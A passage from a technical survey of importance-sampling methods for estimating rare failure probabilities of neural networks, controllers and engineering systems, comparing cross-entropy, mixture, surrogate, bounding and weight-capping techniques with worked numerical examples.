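In the two-sided example, suppose the margin is the signed distance to the nearer edge of the failure region, $s(x) = \max(x-3,\,-3.2-x)$. The top 100 of 1,000 nominal draws lie above 1.55 or below −1.75, about 60 on the right and 40 on the left. The refitted Gaussian has a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 2.06. About 14% of its draws fail, with failures on both sides, so the method can stop. The relative variance is about 14, compared with 490 for naive Monte Carlo.

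### How the method locks on to one region

A different margin can spoil this result even if the network fails on the same inputs. If the margin rises five times as fast on the left, so that $s(x) = \max(x-3,\,5(-3.2-x))$, inputs on the left look very safe until they are close to failing. Only about two of the 100 highest margins in the first round then come from the left, and the refitted Gaussian has mean 1.66 and standard deviation 0.82.

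In the second round, the kept draws lie above 2.71. A draw on the left would be kept only if it fell below −3.14, and the probability of that is about one in 440 million. The next Gaussian is centred at 3.02 with a standard deviation of 0.28. Half of its draws fail, so the method stops and gives an estimate of about 0.00135, with a standard error of about 4% from 1,000 draws. The left-hand failures, which make up a third of $p$, now begin 22 standard deviations from the Gaussian's centre.

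The exact criterion would rule out this proposal, because its divergence $D$ from $q^*$ is about 90, almost all of it from the left-hand failures. But step 3 replaces the true average with a sum over the kept draws, and none of those are on the left. The weights can correct the proportions of the draws in a batch, but they can't make up for a region where the batch has no draws.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, observed this kind of error in a test with two Gaussian inputs and two most likely failure points. They lowered the failure probability to $4.1\times10^{-24}$ and below, and computed the true values with a mixture built from full knowledge of the failure region. The cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian found only one of the two points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, but its reported relative error stayed below 5% in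 all but the rarest setting. A splitting method, which moves samples through successive thresholds, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method gave good estimates when it used a mixture of two Gaussians.

### Recent remedies and their tests

A tester seldom knows how many regions the mixture has to cover, and adding more components can increase the error. Gao and Karniadakis tested the improved cross-entropy method on a two-input function whose failure region has four parts. At the setting where failures were rarest, the average estimate was 4% off with two components and 58% off with four. They suggest that uneven weights are the cause.

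Their alternative, safe cross-entropy sampling, makes two changes. It starts with 20 components and adds a penalty to the fitting step that shrinks the redundant ones until they disappear. It also draws the first batch entirely from a heavy-tailed distribution, which reaches far from the origin, and reduces that distribution's share as the rounds proceed. In a test with three failure regions, one of them easy to overlook, they ran each method 50 times with 1,000 draws per round. At the rarest setting, the results were:

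| Method | Error of the average estimate | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Improved cross-entropy, 3 components | 24% | 7% |
| Improved cross-entropy, 6 components | 31% | 32% |
| Safe cross-entropy | 8% | 15% |

The first row is the most deceptive because its 50 runs gave similar but wrong estimates, even though three components should be enough for three regions. Gao and Karniadakis attribute the error to the third region, which the standard method failed to identify from its samples.

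They also tested a symmetric version of the two-sided example, with flat failure boundaries 5.5 standard deviations away in opposite directions. The safe method's average estimate was within 0.3% of the true value, $3.8\times10^{-8}$, while the standard method's was off by 11% with two components and 22% with five. In a heat-conduction simulation with ten inputs, the safe method gave $4.72\times10^{-7}$, against a reference value of $4.69\times10^{-7}$.

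The heavy-tailed share has almost vanished by the final round, so it helps the search but does not limit the weights in the final estimate. It also helps less as the number of inputs grows, and Gao and Karniadakis varied that number only from 2 to 20.

Subset adaptive importance sampling, introduced in Helal and Elvira's *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), uses several Gaussian proposals and keeps the best 10% of each one's eligible draws. Every proposal therefore contributes to the next threshold, which prevents any one of them from dominating the search. The method assigns each draw to the proposal under which it is most likely, and refits each proposal to the draws assigned to it. If the effective sample size falls too low, it flattens the weights before refitting. The final estimate combines the estimates from all rounds, with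 more weight on the later ones.

Another test of this method used a function with four failure regions but only two most likely failure points, where $p \approx 6.4\times10^{-5}$. With four proposals and 200 draws from each per round, the typical error was 4.5%. Ten such rounds use 8,000 draws, whereas naive Monte Carlo would need almost eight million for the same accuracy. A competing cross-entropy method with four proposals found only two of the regions, and its root mean squared error was about 450%. An underestimate is never more than 100% off, so missing regions cannot explain an error of that size, and some runs must have greatly overestimated $p$.

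The error of Helal and Elvira's method still depends on the number of proposals, and its typical value rose from 4.5% with four proposals to 34% with two. The method can cope with many inputs. In a test with 80 inputs, its estimate was $2.1\times10^{-4}$ against a true value of $2.3\times10^{-4}$, while an older method with a single proposal gave $5.6\times10^{-12}$. However, this test, which went up to 100 inputs, had a single failure region with a flat boundary, so it does not show that the method can find several regions among that many inputs.

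When each run of the system takes hours, even 8,000 runs are too many. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, therefore fit a surrogate, a cheap statistical model of the margin. Theirs is a Gaussian process, which predicts the margin at an untested input together with its uncertainty, and so gives a probability $\pi(x)$ that the input fails. They build a smooth density $\hat q$ that is roughly proportional to $f(x)\,\pi(x)^{0.97}$ and sample from

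$$q_n(x) = (1-\eta_n)\,\hat q_n(x) + \eta_n\,f(x).$$

The nominal share $\eta_n$ shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the total number of nominal draws grows without limit. Every new run improves both the surrogate and the estimate of $p$. The estimate has two parts:

$$p = P\bigl(\text{surrogate predicts failure}\bigr) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{\text{real failure}\} - \mathbf{1}\{\text{predicted failure}\}\bigr].$$

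Millions of surrogate evaluations can determine the first part accurately. Real runs, reweighted to the nominal distribution, supply the correction.

In one test, the five starting points missed three of four failure regions, but the sampler found all four within 45 runs. The estimates settled after about 100 runs when $p$ was 0.002 and about 200 when it was $9\times10^{-5}$. The estimate for a five-input model of a rotating shaft took fewer than 100 runs at $p = 4.7\times10^{-6}$.

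Renganathan and Booth prove that the proposal converges to $q^*$, so every failure region is eventually found. This guarantee is weak for a region that the surrogate confidently classifies as safe, because only the nominal draws can find it. Suppose $\eta_n = 0.3/\sqrt n$ with batches of five, which fits their conditions. A hundred batches then contain about 28 nominal draws. Expecting one hit on a region of probability $10^{-6}$ requires a million nominal draws, which would take more than 500 billion runs. In the experiments, the surrogate's uncertainty probably drove most of the exploration. They also acknowledge that the Gaussian process and the density estimate scale poorly with the number of inputs.

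Gaussian components fit curved failure regions badly. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, replace them with normalizing flows. A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that turns draws from a simple distribution into draws from a complicated one. Because the network is invertible, the density of the result is computable: if $x = T(z)$ and $z$ has density $q_0$, then

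$$q(x) = q_0\bigl(T^{-1}(x)\bigr)\,\bigl|\det J_{T^{-1}}(x)\bigr|.$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives. All the components share one flow but start from different Gaussians. The training loss is lower when the fit to a smoothed version of the failure region is better. It also subtracts a repulsion term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each component and the whole mixture. Overlapping components therefore raise the loss, so training pushes them apart.

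Repulsion stops the components from collapsing onto the same region, but it doesn't show where undiscovered regions lie. To find these, Helal and Elvira take 30% to 50% of the early training draws from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. This works less well when the network has many inputs. If the Cauchy distribution has a scale of one standard deviation, a typical draw for a 784-pixel MNIST image moves about 120 pixels by more than four standard deviations, so it looks nothing like nominal noise. Training with Helal and Elvira's recommended settings of 100 draws per step and at least 1,000 steps also takes at least 100,000 runs, enough for naive Monte Carlo to reach a 10% relative error at $p = 10^{-3}$.

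The evidence for these remedies comes from engineering, not from measurements of neural-network robustness. Gao and Karniadakis used test functions, a mechanical oscillator and heat conduction. The 2025 paper by Helal and Elvira used only test functions. Renganathan and Booth used two test functions, a beam and a shaft. Helal and Elvira describe the test cases for the flow mixtures as reliability problems too. It is still unclear how well any of the four methods would find the failure regions of an image classifier.

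### Predicting failures from weaker agents

Earlier versions of an agent, from partway through training, fail more often than the finished agent. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used these failures to find those of the finished agent. They trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the initial conditions, using data from related but less robust agents, including data already collected during training. They then used its predictions to choose which conditions to test.

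Even with fixed initial conditions, such an agent may sometimes fail and sometimes succeed. Let $h(x)$ be the true probability of failure from conditions $x$, so that $p = \mathbb{E}_f[h(X)]$. The proposal with the lowest variance is then proportional to $f(x)\sqrt{h(x)}$. If the tester uses a predictor $g$ in place of $h$, the mean squared contribution of a run is

$$\mathbb{E}_f\bigl[\sqrt{g(X)}\bigr]\;\mathbb{E}_f\!\left[\frac{h(X)}{\sqrt{g(X)}}\right].$$

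The sampler draws conditions from the nominal distribution and accepts each with probability $\sqrt{g(x)}$. Rejected conditions need only an evaluation of the predictor, which takes far less time than running the simulator.

Suppose one set of initial conditions in a thousand is risky, and the agent fails in 10% of runs from risky conditions and never fails from any others. The failure probability is then $p = 10^{-4}$. With a perfect predictor, the relative variance is 9, so 900 runs give a 10% relative error, while naive Monte Carlo needs a million. Each accepted set of conditions requires screening about 3,200 sets with the predictor.

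Uesato and colleagues tested their method on a simulated humanoid and a simulated car. The method found failures and estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than naive Monte Carlo, in minutes to hours instead of days. Naive Monte Carlo sometimes missed failures entirely, even with as much computation as was used to train the agent.

The formula also shows that underestimating the risk is much more serious than overestimating it, because the square root of $g$ is in the denominator. Overestimating wastes some runs, but if the predictor gives exactly zero for half of the risky conditions, the tester never runs them and the estimate settles at half the true value. The relative variance computed from the runs is still about 9. Keeping the predictions at or above 0.0001 makes the estimate unbiased again, but raises the relative variance to about 5,200, so reaching a 10% error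 takes about half as many runs as with naive Monte Carlo.

Learning from earlier, weaker versions of an agent makes such a mistake less likely when the finished agent fails in the same situations as they did, only less often. A kind of failure that appears late in training may be rare or absent in the earlier data.

### An upper bound from a learned failure region

Every method described so far can miss a failure region and give an estimate that is too low. Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), the main method in the paper by Arief, Huang and colleagues, instead estimates the probability of a larger region that is certain to contain all the failures, so errors in learning that region make the estimate too high.

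The paper first defines an efficiency certificate. An estimator has one if it comes within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $p$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, using a number of draws that grows only polynomially in $\log(1/p)$. In the longer version of the paper, Arief and colleagues note that rare-event theory calls this property logarithmic efficiency. The upper-bound relaxed efficiency certificate drops half of the requirement:

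$$P\bigl(\hat p < (1-\varepsilon)\,p\bigr) \le \delta,$$

again with a number of draws that is polynomial in $\log(1/p)$. The estimate may be far too high, but it is rarely much too low. An estimator that always returned 1 would satisfy this definition, so a certified result is useful only if it is also reasonably close to $p$. To show how large the gap might be, the paper computes a lower bound in a similar way.

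To enclose the failures without examining the system's internals, Deep-PrAE assumes that the failure region is orthogonally monotone, meaning that making a failing input more extreme never makes it safe. In the simplest case, where all failures have non-negative coordinates, this means that if $x$ fails, so does any $x'$ whose coordinates are all at least as large.

Under this assumption, a safe sample $x'$ rules out failures in the whole box between the origin and $x'$, because a failure there would mean that $x'$ fails too. The union of these boxes contains no failures, so everything outside it is an outer approximation of the failure region. In the two-sided example, this reasoning applies to each side separately. If the samples at 2.8 and −3.0 are safe, all failures must lie beyond those points. This gives an upper bound of 0.0039 on the failure probability, about twice the true value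 of 0.0020.

Sampling around the most likely points of this outer region would already give a certified bound, but its boundary has a corner for almost every safe sample near the edge, and each corner may need its own centre. Deep-PrAE smooths the boundary with a neural network:

1. Collect labelled samples with any rare-event method, including one that has missed a region.
2. Train a ReLU classifier $\hat g(x)$ to separate failures from safe inputs.
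3. Choose the highest threshold $\kappa$ for which the area the classifier calls safe, $\hat g(x) < \kappa$, lies entirely inside the union of boxes.
4. Use the mixed-integer search to find all the most likely points of the region $\hat g(x) \ge \kappa$, and estimate the probability of that region by sampling around them.

The third step provides the guarantee, because it lets the classifier label an input safe only if the boxes prove that it is. A weak classifier therefore makes the bound looser but still valid. The solver works on the classifier instead of the system itself, so the tester can choose a classifier small enough for the solver to handle. The final draws don't need the simulator because the classifier labels them.

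In the two-input test, Arief and colleagues gave Deep-PrAE the samples from the single-Gaussian cross-entropy method, whose estimate was 50% too low. Deep-PrAE's upper and lower bounds still enclosed the true value in every setting. In an illustration of the same region, Deep-PrAE found the correct two centres, while the boxes alone produced 64. The upper bound from the boxes alone was up to a hundred times higher than Deep-PrAE's, and at the rarest setting its relative error exceeded 500%, compared with about 40% for Deep-PrAE.

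The driving experiment simulates one car following another for 60 seconds. The human driver in front changes acceleration at random every four seconds, which gives 15 Gaussian inputs. A failure is a collision. The following car uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a safe distance, so the experiment tests a conventional controller, not a neural network. Naive Monte Carlo found no collisions in 10,000 draws. In one setting, Deep-PrAE needed 42 centres, while the boxes alone needed 5,644, which took four times as long to find. Deep-PrAE's relative error was about a third as large.

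The single-Gaussian cross-entropy method and the splitting method again gave stable estimates, but these were lower than the estimates from a 64-component mixture and from a version of Deep-PrAE that checked its final draws in the simulator. Since these methods are more likely to miss failures than to count false ones, Arief and colleagues conclude that the lower values are underestimates. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the two-input test because the true collision probability is unknown.

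They also calculate that checking whether the collision rate is below $10^{-8}$ would take 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for naive Monte Carlo. The calculation's relative error of about 1% is the sampling error of the bound, not the gap between the bound and the collision rate.

The certificate is valid only if the assumption about the failure region is true. Arief and colleagues describe the driving problem as close to orthogonally monotone, which does not meet the theorem's condition. For example, harder braking early on could make the following car slow down enough to avoid a later collision. The assumption has little support for image classifiers, because stronger noise in every pixel can move an image out of a wrong class as well as into it.

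Boxes also cover very little when there are many inputs. The first of two independent nominal draws is more extreme than the second in every coordinate with probability $2^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. This is about one in 33,000 for the 15 driving inputs and about $10^{-236}$ for an MNIST image. Sampling from a more extreme distribution makes the boxes larger, but for images the outer region would still contain almost everything.

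### Deep IS and the traffic-sign test

A bound ten times too high does little to help choose between two classifiers whose error rates differ by a few per cent. Arief, Cen and colleagues therefore present Deep IS in *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*. Deep IS uses the learned failure region only to choose the centres it samples around. It keeps the trained threshold of the classifier that learned the region, and runs every sample through the real system. The estimate counts only real failures, so that classifier's false alarms no longer inflate it. If the classifier misses a region, however, failures there can again be rare among the samples and heavily weighted.

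They tested Deep IS on MicronNet, a traffic-sign classifier with 98.7% accuracy on a German benchmark. They took one correctly classified image from each class, 32 by 32 pixels in size, and added Gaussian noise to every pixel. The learned classifier had four layers with 8 to 32 neurons each. The table gives the number of draws each method needed for a reported relative error of 10%:

| Noise per pixel | Method | Draws | Estimate divided by the naive one |
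|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Naive Monte Carlo | 90,239 | 1 |
| 0.3 | Deep IS | 44,204 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | Deep-PrAE | 21,203 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | Naive Monte Carlo | 18.2 million | 1 |
| 0.2 | Deep IS | 418,983 | 1.02 |
| 0.2 | Deep-PrAE | 118,370 | 14.3 |

At the lower noise level, where the misclassification rate is about two in a million, Deep IS needed about a fortieth as many draws as naive Monte Carlo. At the higher level, where the rate is about 0.09%, it needed half as many as naive Monte Carlo. These counts appear to cover only the final sampling. Including the 40,000 labelled images used to train the classifier would remove most of the reduction in draws at the higher noise level. The search for centres took another 72 hours.

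At the lower noise level, the failure rate is two in a million, so 18.2 million naive draws produce only about 36 failures, and the reference value has a standard error of about 17%. The close agreement therefore shows that Deep IS was roughly right, but the test could not have detected an error of 10%.

Arief and colleagues acknowledge that Deep IS has a much weaker guarantee than Deep-PrAE. In this test, neither method's guarantee fully applied. The learned region had far more than 100 most likely failure points, but the search stopped after the first 100, so failures not covered by sampling around those points could still have had very large weights.

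## Mixing, capping and smoothing the weights

A proposal built by a solver, an attack or a learning method can sample part of the failure region too rarely. The tester can limit the effect on the estimate by changing the sampling distribution or by altering the weights after sampling. These methods make estimates more stable, but few of them help if the proposal never reaches part of the failure region.

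### A fixed share of nominal draws

A defensive mixture takes a fixed share $a$ of its draws from the nominal distribution and the rest from the proposal. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed it as a simple way to make importance sampling more reliable. The mixture has density

$$q_a(x) = a\,f(x) + (1-a)\,q(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x) = \frac{f(x)}{q_a(x)} \le \frac1a.$$

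Every draw gets the weight $f/q_a$, whichever part of the mixture it came from, and the estimate stays unbiased. If 10% of the draws come from the nominal distribution, no weight can exceed 10, regardless of the number of inputs. On MNIST images, sampling only from noise 10% stronger than nominal gave a mean squared weight of about $1.6\times10^5$. Mixing in 10% nominal draws reduces it to at most 10.

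In the two-sided example, suppose the tester replaces $N(3,1)$ with 90% $N(3,1)$ and 10% nominal draws. Almost all draws on the left now come from the nominal share and have a weight of 10. The left-hand part therefore adds $0.000687/0.1 = 0.00687$ to the mean squared contribution, where it used to add 3,409. The right-hand part adds only 0.0000089, so the relative variance is

$$\frac{0.00687 + 0.0000089}{0.002037^2} - 1 \approx 1{,}660.$$

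This is about half a million times lower than before, but still more than three times as high as naive Monte Carlo's 490. Only a tenth of the draws can find the left-hand failures, and those draws search no better than naive ones. A larger nominal share helps, but much less than a second centre does:

| Proposal | Relative variance | Draws for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| $N(3,1)$ alone | 820 million | 82 billion |
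| $N(3,1)$ with 10% nominal | 1,660 | 166,000 |
| Naive Monte Carlo | 490 | 49,000 |
| $N(3,1)$ with 50% nominal | 330 | 33,000 |
| $N(3,1)$ with 90% nominal | 200 | 20,000 |
| Centres at 3 and −3.2, with 10% nominal | 4.5 | 450 |

With $N(3,1)$ as the proposal, the best mixture takes only about 10% of its draws from the proposal and the other 90% by naive Monte Carlo. Bounding the weights prevents a disastrous variance, but it does not help find failures.

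Individual runs can still give misleading estimates. A run of 10,000 draws with a 10% nominal share contains an average of 0.69 left-hand failures, each of which adds 0.001 to the estimate. Half of all runs contain none and give an estimate of about 0.00135 with an apparent standard error of 2%, just as $N(3,1)$ alone did. Another 35% contain one and give about 0.00235, and the remaining 15% give 0.0033 or more. However, a longer run now corrects the error, because about 44,000 draws give a 95% chance of at least one left-hand failure, compared with several billion for $N(3,1)$ alone.

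In general, the ceiling limits the relative variance to $1/(ap) - 1$, roughly $1/a$ times that of naive Monte Carlo. This follows from a bound that He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, state for any quantity. For the example with $a = 0.1$, the limit is 4,900, and the actual relative variance is about a third of that because the proposal misses about a third of $p$. At $p = 10^{-6}$, even a weight of 10 is ten million times the probability being estimated. Vehtari and colleagues warn that a bound on the weights can be so high that, in practice, the estimate behaves as if its variance were infinite.

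Hesterberg generally uses a nominal share between 0.1 and 0.5. He recommends the lower end for accurate estimates of a small probability, and the higher end when the proposal may fit badly. When the proposal is good, a 10% share reduces precision only slightly, because it takes away only a tenth of the useful draws. With both centres in place, a 10% share raises the relative variance from 3.9 to 4.5.

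His own case study had the same structure as the two-sided example. He simulated a power company's oil stock over three winter months, where one bad month or any combination of them could cause a shortage. The probability of a shortage was about 0.003. A proposal shifted towards shortages in only one direction has unbounded weights inside the failure region. Mixing such a proposal half and half with the nominal distribution estimated the shortage probability 12 times as efficiently as naive Monte Carlo. Replacing the single proposal with seven, one for each combination of months, made the estimate 55 times as efficient as naive Monte Carlo. The nominal share was a half in both designs, so the further gain came from covering the separate ways to fail.

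Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They mix the token probabilities of the original model with those of an unsafe version at each step. This caps each token's probability ratio at $1/a$, but the weight of a whole answer can exceed $1/a$ because it multiplies these ratios together.

### Combining several proposals

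A tester with several proposals has to decide how to weight their draws. Suppose 5,000 draws come from $N(3,1)$ and 5,000 from $N(-3.2,1)$. If the tester weights each draw by the proposal it came from and averages the two estimates, the usual result is

$$\tfrac12\,(0.00135 + 0.00069) = 0.00102,$$

which is half of $p$. Each proposal finds the failures on its own side, and the average halves both.

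The balance heuristic, which Eric Veach and Leonidas Guibas developed for computer graphics, avoids this. It weights every draw as if it came from the whole mixture. With $n_j$ draws from each proposal $q_j$ and $n$ in total, the weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\sum_j (n_j/n)\,q_j(x)}.$$

A right-hand failure in the example now counts twice as much as under $N(3,1)$ alone, which makes up for that side receiving half the draws. The usual estimate is then the correct 0.00204. The weight is the same as in the mixtures above, but the tester fixes the number of draws from each component instead of leaving it to chance. Fixing the numbers can never increase the variance, and here it lowers the relative variance from 3.9 to 3.8.

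He and Owen quote Veach's theorem that no other unbiased way of dividing the credit between the proposals can do much better. The variance of the balance heuristic exceeds that of any alternative by at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{\min_j n_j} - \frac1n\right)p^2.$$

With 5,000 draws from each side, this excess is a ten-thousandth of $p^2$, equivalent to a standard error of 1%.

Control variates can remove even this excess. A control variate is a quantity whose true average the tester already knows, so that its error in the sample reveals something about the error of the estimate. Art Owen and Yi Zhou built control variates from the proposals themselves, using the fact that every density integrates to 1. Write $q_\alpha$ for the whole mixture, with shares $\alpha_j$. The estimate becomes

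$$\hat p_\beta = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\mathbf 1\{s(x_i)\ge0\}\,f(x_i) - \sum_j \beta_j\,q_j(x_i)}{q_\alpha(x_i)} + \sum_j\beta_j,$$

and the tester fits the coefficients $\beta_j$ by least squares. He and Owen prove that, with the best coefficients, the variance is no higher than if the tester had kept only the draws from the best proposal and discarded the rest. Bad proposals therefore waste draws but cannot spoil the estimate. Fitting the coefficients to the same draws adds a small bias that becomes negligible in large samples.

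This guarantee is less useful for rare failures than it sounds. If every proposal on the list misses a region, the best of them misses it too. The control variates also mainly reflect harmless draws, which provide little information about failures. In the two-sided example with a 10% nominal share, they would remove less than 0.1% of the variance. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) applies them to driving tests and reports that good coefficients are hard to estimate when the test scenarios have many dimensions.

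He and Owen found the same in a rare-event test with three Gaussian inputs and eight separate failure regions, where $p \approx 6.7\times10^{-5}$. They assumed that the tester knew roughly where the regions were but not how widely to spread the draws, so they used 108 Gaussian proposals plus the nominal distribution:

| Shares of the 109 components | Control variates | Variance reduction over naive Monte Carlo |
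|---|---|---|
| Equal | No | 65 times |
| Equal | Yes | 70 times |
| Optimised | No | 1,664 times |
| Optimised | Yes | 1,677 times |

The large gain came from choosing the shares. He and Owen prove that the variance is a convex function of the shares, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. They estimated the best shares from a pilot run of 10,000 draws, then computed the final estimate from 100,000 new draws.

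A pilot run can assess proposals only on the failures it samples. In the two-sided example, a pilot of 10,000 draws split equally between $N(3,1)$ and the nominal distribution would contain no left-hand failure about 3% of the time. The optimiser would then reduce the nominal share almost to zero and bring back the original problem. He and Owen guard against this by giving every component a minimum share, which they set to a tenth of an equal share in their tests. They prove that such a minimum adds little to the variance.

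### Cutting off the largest weights

A tester who has already taken the draws can still limit the weights by cutting off the largest ones. Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, replaces each weight by

$$w'(x) = \min\bigl(w(x),\,\tau_n\bigr),$$

and recommends $\tau_n = \sqrt n$ as a general choice when the average weight is 1. With 10,000 draws, this sets every weight above 100 to 100. The threshold rises with the sample size, but more slowly than the sample size itself, and Ionides proves that under these two conditions the mean squared error goes to zero, even if the original weights have infinite variance. For a failure probability, his bound on the variance is $\tau_n\,p/n$.

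The bias for a failure estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p'] - p = -\int_{\{s(x)\ge0,\ f(x)>\tau_n q(x)\}} \bigl(f(x) - \tau_n\,q(x)\bigr)\,dx.$$

Truncation cannot raise the estimate from any run, because it lowers the weights of some failures and leaves the others alone. Any bias it introduces is therefore negative, which is dangerous in a safety test because it makes failures seem rarer than they are.

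In the two-sided example with $N(3,1)$ and 10,000 draws, the right-hand weights stay below 0.011, so truncation leaves them unchanged. It reduces the left-hand weights from millions to 100. All but one run in 350,000 contain no left-hand draw and give the same wrong answer as before, 0.00135. The average over all runs also drops to 0.00135, because truncation removes the rare enormous estimates that made the method unbiased. The mean squared relative error falls from 82,000 to 0.11, so by this measure the estimator improves about 700,000-fold, even though the result of almost every run is unchanged.

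In that one run, truncation hides evidence of a problem. Without it, a left-hand draw would push the estimate above 100, which is impossible for a probability, and the tester would investigate. After truncation, the estimate is a believable 0.011. Truncation also delays the estimate's correction as draws accumulate. After 82 billion draws, the untruncated estimate has a standard error of 10%, while the truncated one is still 30% too low on average because its threshold has risen only to about 286,000.

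Ionides had other problems in mind, such as calculating the likelihood of reported cholera deaths under a model of the disease. In that test, the proposal fits the centre of the target well and the tails poorly. Truncation clearly reduced the error, and $\sqrt n$ did about as well as the best fixed threshold. He also gives a rule for choosing the threshold from the data by minimising an estimate of the squared error. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) likewise chooses a cap from the data, with guarantees for finite samples. Such rules must estimate the bias from the available draws, and in the example those draws contain no weights to cut. Ionides acknowledges that the bias is hardest to estimate where truncation matters most.

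The truncated estimate has an expected value of at most $p$, so a lower confidence limit on that value is also a valid lower limit on $p$. Such a limit can be computed from the samples because the truncated terms are bounded. Truncation can therefore help to show that a network fails too often, but not that it fails rarely enough.

### Smoothing the largest weights

Pareto smoothing replaces the largest weights with less erratic values instead of cutting them all to the same level. Vehtari and colleagues take the $M$ largest of $S$ weights and fit the generalised Pareto distribution whose shape estimate $\hat k$ also serves as their diagnostic. With $u$ as the cutoff and $\hat\sigma$ as the fitted scale, the $z$-th smallest of these $M$ weights becomes

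$$u + \frac{\hat\sigma}{\hat k}\left[\left(1-\frac{z-\frac12}{M}\right)^{-\hat k} - 1\right], \qquad z = 1,\dots,M.$$

These values are evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution. The largest weight in a sample varies greatly from run to run, but its fitted value varies less because it depends on all $M$ weights. A final step caps the smoothed weights at the largest observed weight.

Vehtari and colleagues compared the methods using an exponential target and exponential proposals, some of which were so narrow that the weights had infinite variance. Over 1,000 simulations at each setting, smoothing always had a lower error than unmodified weights. It also had a lower error than truncation except at one setting with intermediate sample sizes, where they suspect that the truncation rule happened to fit the weights perfectly. Smoothing has less bias than truncation but slightly more variance.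 It is most useful when $\hat k$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies smoothing to methods that reweight samples repeatedly.

As with the diagnostic, the tester has to treat the weights of the failures separately, because the 300 largest of 10,000 weights from $N(3,1)$ all belong to harmless inputs. The largest 212 of the roughly 5,000 failing weights lie close together just below 0.011, so smoothing barely changes them and the estimate stays at 0.00135. Smoothing can help when the draws reach the edge of an under-covered region, but it can't produce a weight of 1.33 million when the largest failing weight in the sample is 0.011.

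### Weights that add up to one

All the estimates so far need the exact nominal density, but sometimes the tester knows it only up to a constant. For example, the nominal distribution might be Gaussian noise restricted to images that pass a plausibility check. Its density is proportional to the Gaussian density on those images, but the constant depends on the unknown probability of passing.

Self-normalised importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights:

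$$\tilde p = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1\{s(x_i)\ge0\}\,w(x_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i)}.$$

An unknown constant multiplies the sums in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The estimate has a small bias that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Owen (2025), in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, points out that the proposal must now cover every input the nominal distribution can produce, including those on which the network behaves properly, because the denominator depends on all of them.

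A proposal aimed at failures usually covers the harmless inputs badly, so the average weight in a typical run is too low. Self-normalising divides the estimate by this average. In the one-sided toy case the average is about 0.2, which turns an accurate estimate of $10^{-6}$ into about $5\times10^{-6}$. In the two-sided example it is about 0.8, which raises the estimate from 0.00135 to about 0.0017. This is closer to the true 0.0020 only by luck, because the missing weight comes from harmless inputs and not from the left-hand failures.

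Hesterberg measured the error in estimating the 1% chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, using only 40 draws per estimate. With the proposal distribution centred on the threshold, the typical error was 0.26 percentage points for the ordinary estimate and 2.0 for the self-normalised one. Mixing a 10% share of the nominal distribution into the proposal reduced the self-normalised estimate's error to 0.49 points and left the ordinary estimate's almost unchanged. He recommends the ordinary estimate for small probabilities whenever the tester can compute it.

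The defensive mixture is harder to use when the nominal density's normalising constant is unknown, because the mixture's density includes the exact nominal density. Hesterberg suggests building a substitute from several known distributions, including one that resembles the centre of the nominal distribution and another with tails at least as heavy as the nominal distribution's.

Self-normalising also sets a limit on accuracy that no proposal can overcome. The best proposal has density proportional to $f(x)\,|\mathbf 1\{s(x)\ge0\} - p|$, which spends half of its draws on failures and half on harmless inputs. For a rare failure its relative variance is about 4 in large samples, so a 10% error takes at least 400 draws. Owen removes the limit by using one proposal $q_+$ for failures and another, $q_-$, for everything else. If $f_u$ is the density without its constant, his method for a failure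 indicator reduces to

$$\hat p = \frac{A}{A+B}, \qquad A = \text{mean of } \mathbf 1\{s\ge0\}\,\frac{f_u}{q_+}, \qquad B = \text{mean of } \mathbf 1\{s<0\}\,\frac{f_u}{q_-},$$

where the first mean is over draws from $q_+$ and the second over draws from $q_-$. Each proposal can specialise, and the variance approaches zero as both improve. However, failures that $q_+$ seldom reaches are still missing from $A$ in most runs.

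### An upper bound that allows for unseen failures

The confidence intervals discussed earlier do not account for regions that the proposal rarely visits. A known upper bound on the weights limits how much probability a given number of draws can miss in those regions.

In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) test controllers by sampling from a mixture. A viable initial set contains starting conditions from which a system should meet its specification, such as a car braking without a collision. Engineers often compute the set from a simplified model, so some of its points may fail in reality. The method explores the set with a detailed simulator, trains a Gaussian process to predict which starting points fail, and encloses the predicted failures in a polytope. It then draws new samples from a mixture of the uniform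 distribution on the polytope and the nominal distribution.

If the nominal share is $a$, every draw contributes between 0 and $1/a$ to the estimate. Dietrich and colleagues rescale these contributions to lie between 0 and 1 and apply an empirical Bernstein inequality, which bounds an average using the variance observed in the sample. With probability at least $1-\beta$ over $N$ draws,

$$p \;\le\; \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac1a,$$

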